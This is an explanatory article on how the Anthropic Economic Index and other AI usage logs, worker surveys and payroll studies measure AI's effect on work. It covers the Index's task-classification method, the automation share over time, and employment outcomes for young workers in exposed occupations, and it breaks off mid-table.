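# Can AI usage data such as the Anthropic Economic Index show how AI is changing work?

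## How the Anthropic Economic Index turns Claude conversations into data on work

The Anthropic Economic Index (the Index) is a series of reports and datasets that Anthropic has published since February 2025 on how people use its AI model, Claude. The Index sorts conversations by the work task they resemble and by whether the person hands that task to Claude or works on it with Claude. Economists use the figures to study jobs and productivity, but they disagree about how much one company's records can show about how AI is changing work.

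Usage logs, a provider's own records of conversations or requests to its models, can be large and quickly available. A typical Index sample holds a million conversations from a single week, and Anthropic published its report on a week in early February 2026 before the end of March. Logs also record what people did, so they don't depend on memory as surveys do. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the paper behind the first release, that forecasts, experiments and occasional surveys cannot keep up with real use as the models change. However, a conversation comes with no job title, employer or payslip, so Anthropic has to infer everything about work from the text.

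The Anthropic Economic Index uses a framework from labour economics that treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may take over while others stay with the person. O*NET, a database sponsored by the US government, lists nearly 20,000 tasks and links each to one or more occupations. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, by some stated measure. Before the Index, exposure scores were mostly based on judgements about what the models could do. In 2023, for instance, Eloundou and colleagues forecast that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80% of US workers. For the Index, Handa and colleagues set out to count the tasks people actually use a model for.

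### From a conversation to an occupation

Anthropic does the counting with Clio, a system in which AI models summarise and group conversations so that analysts see totals rather than individual chats. Anthropic likens Clio to Google Trends and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026).

In an invented example, a bakery owner pastes the code for her shop's online order form into Claude.ai, the consumer app, and asks Claude to fix an error. Claude rewrites a line. She pastes back a second error message, Claude fixes that too, and she leaves.

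Her conversation first has to be in the sample. For the main analysis, Handa and colleagues drew a million conversations from free and Pro accounts between 16 and 23 December 2024, excluding all business customers. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then judges whether each conversation possibly involves an occupational task. The word "possibly" makes this a broad filter, and the bakery conversation passes.

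Claude next matches the conversation to an O*NET task. The full list is too long to give Claude at once, so the researchers had Claude group the 19,530 tasks under 474 broader ones, and those under 12 that are broader still. Starting with the broadest level, Claude picks the best match at each one. For the bakery, it might pick information technology, then software development and website maintenance, then a task about finding the source of web page problems. Claude must choose a single task, but the researchers got similar results when they allowed up to three.

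Clio then counts the conversations on each task and drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, partly to protect privacy and partly to reduce noise. Each remaining conversation is divided equally among the occupations O*NET lists for its task, so if there are two, each receives half a conversation. The conversation about the bakery's order form therefore counts towards web administrators, or whichever occupations share the task, rather than bakers.

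A separate prompt has Claude classify how the person worked by picking whichever of five patterns appears most often, or none. Two patterns count as automation: directive, where the person hands over the whole task with minimal interaction, and feedback loop, where the person mainly passes back results from outside, such as error messages. The other three count as augmentation: task iteration, where the person refines Claude's output over several turns; learning, where the person wants an explanation; and validation, where the person asks Claude to check their work. The bakery owner only relayed errors, so her conversation is a feedback loop and counts as automation. If she had asked for a friendlier confirmation message and then a shorter one, it would have counted as augmentation.

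The first sample split into 57% augmentation and 43% automation. About 36% of occupations showed use in at least a quarter of their tasks, some 11% in at least half, and only 4% in three quarters or more. The bar for "use" is low, since a task needs only 15 conversations out of a million to count. Physical therapists reach the one-quarter mark through tasks in research and patient education, while their hands-on treatment does not appear at all. The 36% therefore reflects how many of an occupation's tasks appear in the data. It does not measure how much of a therapist's week goes through Claude, and the people behind the 15 conversations may not be therapists. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), published in March, puts the share of occupations at the one-quarter mark at about 49%, but that number accumulates tasks over successive samples and so can only go up.

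### The automation share since 2025

Anthropic has repeated the count several times. Since August 2025 it has also sampled use of its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The two data series need to be kept separate.

| Data from | Claude.ai: automation | Claude.ai: augmentation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 43% (later 41%) | 57% (later 56%) | no data |
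| February to March 2025 | smaller share | larger share | no data |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | sharply lower |
| Spring 2026 | no overall share in the main text | no overall share in the main text | no overall share in the main text |

The August row comes from *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, which Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) published that September. They call it the first report in which automation exceeded augmentation, so augmentation was still ahead in March 2025, when Anthropic (2025) updated the dataset with conversations from a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The November row comes from the January 2026 report, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), which also gives the lower pair of figures for the first sample. Those figures add up to 97%, apparently because the later count includes conversations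 that fit none of the five patterns. Anthropic showed the Claude.ai shares for February 2026 in a chart. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a third-party summary, gives automation as 44%, and the trade site PPC Land gives augmentation as 53%.

Directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% of the total in the eight months to August 2025, which looked dramatic at the time. Appel and colleagues offered two main explanations. Better models might get more right at the first attempt, so that people have less to correct, or people might be learning to delegate. They point out that the first raises the risk of displacement, while the second favours the workers who adapt fastest. They also allow that the users themselves may have changed. The log cannot distinguish between these explanations. Claude also gained new features during this period, including web search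 and a research mode, and tasks matching those features grew.

Appel and colleagues had also switched the model that classifies conversations from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. When they ran the August data through the older model, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. Directive use still rose significantly, so at least some of the increase was real. But with the older model's labels, automation would almost certainly not have overtaken augmentation.

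By November, automation's lead had disappeared. Anthropic found the shift back across a broad range of occupations and suggested that new features (file creation, persistent memory and reusable workflow instructions called Skills) had encouraged people to work alongside Claude. It had also changed the classifier again, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls the effect of such switches modest, but the classifier change could account for a good part of the reversal, because automation fell by four points between August and November, exactly the difference between the two models' results on the August data.

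By February 2026 the mix of work and users had changed. Coding was moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose traffic appears in the API sample. Handa and colleagues had found that the vast majority of feedback-loop conversations, which count as automation, were about code, so this move removes some automation from the Claude.ai figures even if people delegate as much as before. New sign-ups brought in casual users, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday in the sample week.

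The API figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic sees each API record as a single request and answer, with nothing linking it to what came before. A person who iterates ten times leaves ten records that may each look like a plain instruction, so some of the 77% probably comes from the format. Claude Code added to the problem by splitting one piece of coding work into many small calls. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic describes coding as moving into more automated workflows on the API, but also reports that API automation fell sharply. PPC Land attributes this apparent contradiction to how workflows are classified, which seems likely, though the main text of the report gives no cause.

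In June 2026, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with a continuous daily sample and began reporting chat together with Cowork, its agent product for longer tasks (Anthropic, 2026). The daily data show that usage varies enough for a single week to mislead. Personal use accounts for around 35% of usage on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

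In its January report, Anthropic said the underlying trend was still towards automation, since 45% was above the starting point. On the comparable figures, the automation share on Claude.ai rose from 41% to 44% in thirteen months, which is too small a change to establish a trend, given that Anthropic used several classifiers and its products changed over that time. No newer figure has appeared. In mid-November 2026 Anthropic still dated the last update of the Index dashboard to 26 June, and the newer work on its *Economics* page later that month was a set of separate studies on topics including scientists' use of Claude and robots.

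### What counts as automation

Even in a consistently measured series, a shift in the automation share may reflect a change of software more than a change in anyone's job, because how much people hand over to Claude depends a good deal on which product they use. In the June 2026 report, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt, even though the requests are similar. Anthropic also had Claude score how much decision-making each conversation leaves to the AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher. About two thirds of that gap comes from people delegating more on the same kind of task. When the comparison is limited to Sonnet models, the gap is still 0.26.

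Delegating a task is also different from delegating the decisions in it. Anthropic gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which counts as automation although it leaves Claude little to decide. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in some 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Many of those sessions would look like automation even though an expert was in charge.

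The distinction between the categories has also become less clear. The 2025 prompt classifies a conversation as a feedback loop if the person mainly relays results from outside, and as iteration if the person refines Claude's output. In June 2026, Anthropic gave the example of a feedback loop in which someone asks for an edit to an email and then asks for a more casual version. The 2025 prompt would classify that as iteration, and therefore as augmentation. The inconsistency matters beyond Anthropic because a Stanford study of payroll records has already adopted the label.

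In April 2026 Anthropic began asking its users which tasks they hand off to AI and what they expect of it. It linked about 9,700 respondents' answers to their usage, sampling up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and excluding anyone with fewer than five. People with a higher share of automated sessions were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job, as well as on meaning, autonomy and human contact at work. The link was strongest for pay and finding a new job.

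Selection could explain this, since people who are enthusiastic about AI may be readier to hand it whole tasks. Anthropic concedes that it cannot rule this out, but notes that the results barely change when it controls for how long someone has used Claude.ai, which it treats as a proxy for enthusiasm. The proxy is rough, because enthusiasm varies among both early and recent users. The sample is also narrow. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, whose automation share was about 7 points lower than men's in similar occupations, and the sample excludes anyone who lost a job and stopped using Claude. In Anthropic's earlier study of 81,000 users, a fifth of respondents voiced concern about displacement, and the worry was concentrated among early-career workers and in the occupations where Claude does the most work. The two findings, neither of which measures changes in pay, are compatible,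 since people in heavily affected occupations may worry more while those who delegate the most within them worry less.

### Objections to the mapping

Handa and colleagues anticipated most of the criticism of their method, and Anthropic has since addressed some of it. The researchers accept that a task label does not identify the user's job, because some nutrition questions come from dietitians and others from people planning dinner. A check on their sample put non-work conversations at 23% after screening and found that most of these still matched an occupational task. The January 2026 report added a classifier that sorts every conversation into work, coursework or personal use. The classifier labelled 46% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal. The non-work share was therefore 54%, far above the 23% in the first check, though that check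 used a looser scale with a "possibly work" grade.

This improvement lets anyone studying jobs set the recipes and homework aside. But the bakery conversation is work, and it still counts towards web administrators. The June survey, in which people gave their occupation, suggests that such cases are common. Managers made up 23% of respondents, while management tasks accounted for 4% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that managers use Claude for things other than managing.

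Claude's role as the classifier is also a source of error. Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and judged Claude's choice of O*NET task acceptable in 86% of them and its choice of collaboration pattern the best available in 90.7%. They could read only conversations on which users had sent feedback, and these may not be typical. The 9% error rate for collaboration patterns would matter less if the errors stayed the same from one report to the next, but the classifier keeps changing, and the whole series has moved by only eight points.

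In a second, more informative check, the researchers grouped conversations into clusters, assigned the clusters to tasks, and compared the results with those from classifying each conversation separately. The two methods agreed closely on broad occupational categories, with a correlation of at least 0.95. The lowest correlation was 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. Handa and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to near-duplicate entries in O*NET, and they are probably right. Whatever the cause, the Index is fairly reliable for broad groups of occupations but not very reliable for individual tasks.

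Anthropic has become more candid about this over time. It describes the classifiers added in January 2026 as accurate in direction only. In August 2026, it reported on a pilot in which three outside research groups ran their own studies through the tool. It wrote that results depend on how a researcher words the question, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The groups first tested their questions on a public set of chats, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Opening the tool to outsiders is a partial remedy, because they can ask different questions but can't read the chats either.

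O*NET is a fixed list of American jobs, so it has no entry for work that AI creates and may fit occupations in other countries badly. Its wording is also so general that a debugging task can mean fixing one line or overhauling a whole codebase. To work around the fixed list, Anthropic also publishes groupings that Clio builds from the conversations themselves. To address the general wording, it added estimates in January 2026 of how long each task would take a person without AI. The June report added a classification by output with more than 30 types, the most common being explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). None of these measures requires a list of occupations, but finding out which jobs are affected still requires O*NET.

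The hardest objection is that the data doesn't show what happens after the chat. Handa and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a person pastes the code in unchanged, checks it, rewrites it or throws it away, and that editing outside the chat window could make the true share of augmentation higher than 57%. Since January 2026, Anthropic has had Claude judge whether each task succeeded. Claude judged that it did in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records from November 2025. The outside pilot comes a little closer to showing how people use the output. Researchers at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it word for word. But the researchers had only the conversations, so they couldn't see changes made later in a document or code editor.

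## What other companies' logs and surveys of workers and firms show

The Index covers only people who chose to use Claude, so its figures may not apply to work in general. Records from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google make it hard to argue that these people resemble other AI users, and surveys make it hard to argue that they resemble the whole workforce.

### Coding on Claude, writing on ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studies consumer use of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Automated classifiers sorted a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, according to a summary from Harvard's D3, a research institute. United Nations University explains that the researchers compared occupations using a data clean room, a secure system that gave them results only for groups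 of 100 or more users.

Work messages to ChatGPT grew steadily, but personal messages grew faster, so the non-work share rose from 53% to more than 70%. At work, people mostly used ChatGPT for writing. Programming made up 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages, whereas Appel and colleagues put coding at 36% of Claude.ai use in August 2025.

Part of this gap comes from how the two companies count. The Index's filter for work tasks removes some personal chat. OpenAI classifies single messages, with up to ten earlier ones as context, while Anthropic classifies whole conversations, so a long exchange counts many times in OpenAI's data and once in Anthropic's. But even among ChatGPT's work messages, technical help of all kinds makes up only about 10%.

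Data from workplace products suggest that most of the remaining gap comes from who uses Claude and what they use it for. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 82% to 89% of the use of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, is for work. Coding does not dominate there, since looking things up and refining text account for almost 60% of requests. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, where the most common uses were writing, communication and pulling information together. Some of those organisations' programmers may well do their coding in Claude or another specialised tool, and each company's logs cover only its own products.

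ChatGPT's and Claude's users also differ. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) estimates that users with typically female names now account for most ChatGPT use. In the survey that Anthropic linked to usage, 12% of respondents were women. The respondents may not represent all Claude users, but the difference is very large.

OpenAI now regularly updates its consumer data, *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026. The data leave out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical uses. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task ("doing"). This category is broader than the Index's automation category. If someone requests a draft and then five revisions, every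 request counts as "doing", but the Index would probably classify the conversation as augmentation.

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 15 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, mainly with the Gemini app and Google's AI search. Work made up 14% of the conversations. In non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design, fewer than 10% of conversations were attempts to automate a task from end to end. The automation share on Claude.ai two months earlier was 44%, but the Index defines automation much more broadly, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether Claude's users delegate more than Gemini's.

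Google and Anthropic both found AI use in many occupations, but in few of the tasks within most of them. Google saw AI use in more than three quarters of tasks for only 3% of occupations, close to the 4% in the first Index sample, though the two companies set different thresholds for what counts as use.

### Microsoft's list of 40 jobs

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tried to depend less on one platform's users. They took about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024, and had a model classify the activities in each one twice, once for the user's goal and once for the AI's action. If someone asks for help with a faulty computer, the goal is to fix a computer problem and the AI's action is to advise someone on using technology. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap. The researchers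 treat goals as a sign of the work AI assists and actions as a sign of the work it performs.

They then calculated an "AI applicability score" for each occupation from its O\*NET work activities. An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. Its contribution is the product of three numbers: the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task, the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and the activity's importance to the occupation. If these were 80%, 50% and 10% (invented numbers), the activity would contribute 0.04. They added up the contributions once for goals and once for actions, then averaged the two totals.

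An occupation can get a high score even if nobody in it uses Copilot. Interpreters and historians ranked first and second in the original ranking because their listed activities are mostly gathering, explaining and writing down information, which all kinds of people ask chatbots to help with. The score also counts a rare activity the same as a very common one once both pass the 0.05% threshold. That makes the score less sensitive to which platform supplied the data, but its absolute level depends heavily on where the threshold is set, so the researchers recommend using it mainly to compare occupations.

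Windows Central's *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles* (2025) presented the jobs at the top of the list as in danger. It also said the ranking reflected how often people in each profession used AI, which the conversations could not show. Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement* replied that the study drew no conclusions about jobs being eliminated and that a job is more than its tasks. The study gives the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers.

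Gizmodo said Microsoft had an obvious interest in playing down disruption. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but Microsoft was right about the method, because the score does not measure hiring, pay or demand. This limit matters more now that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the scores in its own AI exposure categories.

### Workers who don't appear in the logs

A survey can start from a known population and include people who never use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses four waves of a US survey conducted between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 respondents. Workers gave their occupation, saw its ten most important O\*NET tasks, and said which of these they did and which they did with generative AI.

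In four out of five detailed occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but no task had an adoption rate above 70%. The task explained only about 11% of the variation in who used AI. Including differences between individuals raised that to 44%, and demographic characteristics explained little of that increase. People doing nearly the same work therefore often differ in whether they use AI, and only those who use it can appear in a log.

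Bick and colleagues also compared their results with the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot data. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 across tasks. The researchers attribute this mostly to classification. An O\*NET task combines an activity with the purpose it serves in a job, but the classifier usually has no information about the user's job, so it assigns a generic task. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. For most people, editing is part of another task, such as preparing a legal document. The bakery owner's code was assigned to web administrators for the same reason.

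This explanation is convincing for editing, but it probably doesn't account for all the disagreement. The Copilot data are from 2024 and the Claude file is from March 2025, both before the survey began asking about tasks, and Anthropic has since published newer task-level data. Self-reports also contain errors. When the researchers looked at basic activities rather than O\*NET tasks, writing ranked first both in earlier waves of the survey and in OpenAI's data. This suggests that logs are better evidence of what people do with AI than of which occupations those activities belong to.

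Even if every chat were labeled correctly, a task's share of chats would not measure how many of the people doing it use AI, because the share also depends on how common the task is and how many chats each instance takes. Suppose task A makes up 4% of all work and 20% of it involves AI, while task B makes up 1% of all work and 60% of it involves AI. If each instance done with AI takes one chat, A produces a third more chats than B, even though AI use is three times as common in B.

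### Counting people and counting firms

Surveys also produce very different adoption rates. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives a latest figure of 45%, up from 33% in the third quarter of 2024. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's figure of 52%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports both the Census Bureau's figure for firms, which was 18% at the end of 2025, and an estimate from senior business leaders that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI.

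| Survey | Unit | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, second quarter of 2026 | Employees | Any use of AI in their role | 52% |
| Gallup, second quarter of 2026 | Employees | Use a few times a week or more | 30% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming, second quarter of 2026 | Employed adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | 45% |
| Census Bureau, end of 2025 | Firms | The firm has adopted AI | 18% |
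| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Labour force | Working at a firm that has adopted AI | 78% |

Survey estimates of how many workers use AI differ partly because the questions are worded differently. Gallup asks about AI of any kind, and Kemp (2026), in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, defines use as at least a few times a year, so someone who tried a chatbot twice in a year may count. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and let respondents decide what qualifies.

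Allen thinks the gap between 18% and 78% probably comes mostly from differences in what each survey counts. For example, if 99 firms have five workers each, one firm has 505, and only the large firm adopts AI, then 1% of firms have adopted it, but about half of all workers have an employer that has. If half of the large firm's staff use it, the rate among workers is about 25%. Surveys could correctly report any of these three figures. Allen adds that respondents also know different things and may want to appear up to date. In Gallup's survey, one in five employees didn't know whether their organisation had integrated AI.

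### The geographic AI Usage Index

In September 2025, Appel and colleagues introduced Anthropic's AI Usage Index, which divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 2% of the working-age population and 1% of the use scores 0.5. Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, compared with 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Within the United States, Washington, DC had the highest score at 3.82, followed by Utah at 3.78.

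Across countries, the score rises strongly with income. Appel and colleagues warn that if AI raises productivity most where people use it most, it could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. But the score measures only Claude use, which can be low even where people use other AI products. Anthropic may not offer Claude in a country, a subscription may be too expensive relative to local wages, Claude may work less well in the local language, or people may prefer a rival. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT has grown fastest in relative terms in Africa and Asia, and that more than half of its active users write mainly in a language other than English. It credits its free and low-cost plans with widening access. Since the index compares shares, a country's score can also fall while its Claude use is growing.

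The link between income and AI use also appears beyond Claude. Iscenko and colleagues adjusted for how widely people in each country use Google's apps and still found that 1% higher income per person goes with about 0.9% higher AI use. But several middle-income countries in Latin America and the Middle East used AI about as much as Western Europe did. The general pattern therefore looks solid, but a country's position in the Claude ranking is weak evidence of how much it uses AI.

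Geography also affects the automation figures. Coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. People in countries where Claude is used less also delegated more to it, even after Appel and colleagues adjusted for the mix of tasks. If Claude spreads in those countries, the global automation share could rise without anyone changing how they work.

### Who controls the data

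The companies that hold these records also sell the products, so they benefit from evidence that AI is widely used, which helps them win customers, and that it displaces few workers, which helps them with governments. Iscenko and colleagues report finding no evidence in Google's data that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale. This is not very reassuring, because the data leave out the content of paid API requests, Google's office software and its agentic coding, where businesses are more likely to automate work.

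Outside co-authors don't fully solve the problem. Two academics on the ChatGPT Enterprise study worked as paid contractors for OpenAI, and the researchers analysed only a random sample of OpenAI's public-company customers to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information. Anthropic funds outside research through its Economic Futures Program, launched in June 2025, and consults an advisory council of economists, but it still decides what data to release.

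Open datasets are a better safeguard, though a partial one. Anthropic and OpenAI publish task-level statistics and Microsoft publishes its scores, so Bick and colleagues could compare them with a survey and find the problem with editing tasks. They left out Google because it had not released task-level data. Foundations and a Harvard institute funded their work, although David Deming, a member of the team, also co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT study. Outsiders can use public totals to test a company's conclusions, but they can't check the labels without the conversations, which Microsoft says it cannot release for legal and privacy reasons.

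## Usage-based exposure scores tested against employment records

Economists can compare Anthropic's task-level statistics with employment records to test whether jobs are changing most in the occupations whose tasks people bring to Claude. The records show young workers falling behind in occupations exposed to AI. It is much less clear whether AI is the cause, or how much the Claude data add to the evidence.

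### Predicted and observed exposure

In their 2023 forecast, Eloundou and colleagues rated each O\*NET task. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's predicted exposure is the average score of its tasks.

In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published *Labor market impacts of AI*, which combines these ratings with Claude usage in a new score called observed exposure. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) gives the formula. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it at least 0.5 and it appears at least 100 times in Claude's work-related traffic. Its weight ranges from 0.5, if people only use Claude to augment their work on it, to 1, if they fully automate it. An occupation's score is the average of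 these weights, adjusted for Claude's estimates of how much time each task takes.

An invented office job has three tasks. Data entry takes up half the week and is fully automated, so it counts in full. Drafting letters takes up 30% of the week, but people do it together with Claude, so it counts half. Ordering supplies takes up the remaining 20% and rarely appears in Claude's traffic, so it counts as zero. Observed exposure is 50% + 15% + 0% = 65%. If Eloundou and colleagues rated the first two tasks 1 and the last one 0.5, predicted exposure would be 50% + 30% + 10% = 90%.

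For computing and mathematical occupations, predicted exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory take the gap as a sign that AI is far from doing all it theoretically could. They are probably right, but part of the gap comes from the scoring, which gives a task only half weight if programmers work on it together with Claude, even if every programmer does so. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations with an observed exposure of zero.

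A low score is hard to interpret. Eloundou and colleagues rated the task of authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude doing it. Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task may be missing because AI is no use for it, because adoption is slow, or because people use another product, as lawyers do with specialised legal services. In the survey that Anthropic linked to usage, people said AI could do more of their work than their occupation's observed exposure suggested, though the survey mostly reached frequent users.

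Observed exposure also depends partly on predicted exposure. A task that Eloundou and colleagues rated 0 stays at 0 however often people use Claude for it. Their ratings reflect the models of early 2023, so observed exposure can miss work that only later models can do.

### Job projections, unemployment and hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory first compared their score with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of observed exposure, projected growth over the decade was 0.6 points lower. Predicted exposure alone had no such link, which suggests that the usage data add information. But the link is slight, and the projections are only forecasts, so it doesn't show that anyone has lost a job to AI.

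The economists also compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% whose occupations score zero. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. The gap between the two groups' rates has grown only slightly since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the increase is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would detect a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%. It would miss a smaller effect, or one that affected all occupations equally.

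McCrory has since repeated the comparison with newer data. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, he again found no worsening for exposed workers relative to other workers in July 2026.

Unemployment is a poor measure for people starting their careers, however. The survey records an unemployed person's previous occupation, which many new entrants don't have, and others may stay in education or stop looking. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also counted how many 22 to 25-year-olds started a new job each month. Starts in unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% a month, while starts in the most exposed ones fell by about half a percentage point. On average, the rate of job starts in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. (The original chart had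 the labels of the two groups reversed, which Anthropic corrected on 8 March, according to the trade site TechInformed.)

### What payrolls show about young workers

Payroll records offer much larger samples. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. In the August 2026 version, with data through June 2026, they find no economy-wide displacement. Total employment in their sample has grown about 6% since November 2022, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it has grown about 4%.

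Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment since November 2022 has fallen about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10% in the other three. Young employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than losing more of those they already employ, so a count of layoffs would miss most of the change. Base pay has hardly diverged between the exposed occupations and the rest.

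Brynjolfsson and colleagues get the 19% figure by ranking occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, without using Claude data. They find similar patterns with five other measures, including Microsoft's applicability score. The Index adds the split between automation and augmentation. The researchers enter three of its measures into one regression, so each estimate holds the other two constant: how much of an occupation's Claude use is automation, how much is augmentation, and how much use there is overall.

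Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation in an occupation. The estimates for augmentation and overall use were not statistically significant. The reduction associated with automation was 3.6 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more augmentation.

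This result is suggestive because a simple count of Claude conversations would not have shown it. Replacing the March 2025 release of the Index with three later ones that include API traffic gives a similar result, 8.4 points. But this only tests whether the usage measures are stable, since both regressions use the same employment figures. Anthropic also recorded the usage in 2025 and 2026, after part of the decline had already happened. Firms that had stopped hiring juniors for other reasons may have handed more work to Claude as a result.

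The researchers stress that their findings are descriptive, and their most serious caveat concerns education. Without controls, young workers' employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. The smaller figure is the better estimate if something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. It is not possible to tell from the data which is right. The published regression on automation has no education control, so it is unclear how much of the 9.8 points would remain with one.

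Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in these occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 are harder to attribute to the end of the boom, because relative employment kept falling for more than three years after it had returned to its earlier level. Higher interest rates don't seem to explain the decline either, since controlling for occupations' sensitivity to them leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

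The size of the gap between the most and least exposed occupations may be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points, and not statistically significant, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed its population weights. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarizes the revision, adds that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to modelling choices.

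Hiring of young people into white-collar jobs exposed to AI seems to have slowed, and AI is a plausible contributor, but nobody can yet say how much it has contributed.

### Correcting for who uses Claude

Any result that relies on Claude data also depends on which occupations show up there. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measure this with a representation ratio:

representation ratio = share of conversations ÷ share of employment

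Computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 3.4% of US employment, a ratio of about 9.4. For food preparation, the shares are 0.7% and 8.8%, a ratio of about 0.08.

Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of exposure score affects the results by running the same regression with different scores. They used 13.1 million American Community Survey records from 2015 to 2024 to test whether employment fell in more exposed occupations after 2022. They also reweighted some scores to match the workforce by dividing each occupation's score by its representation ratio.

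| Exposure score | Employment effect per standard deviation (percentage points) | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure, as published | −0.139 | Yes |
| Observed exposure, reweighted | −0.010 | No |
| Microsoft Copilot score | −0.191 | Yes |
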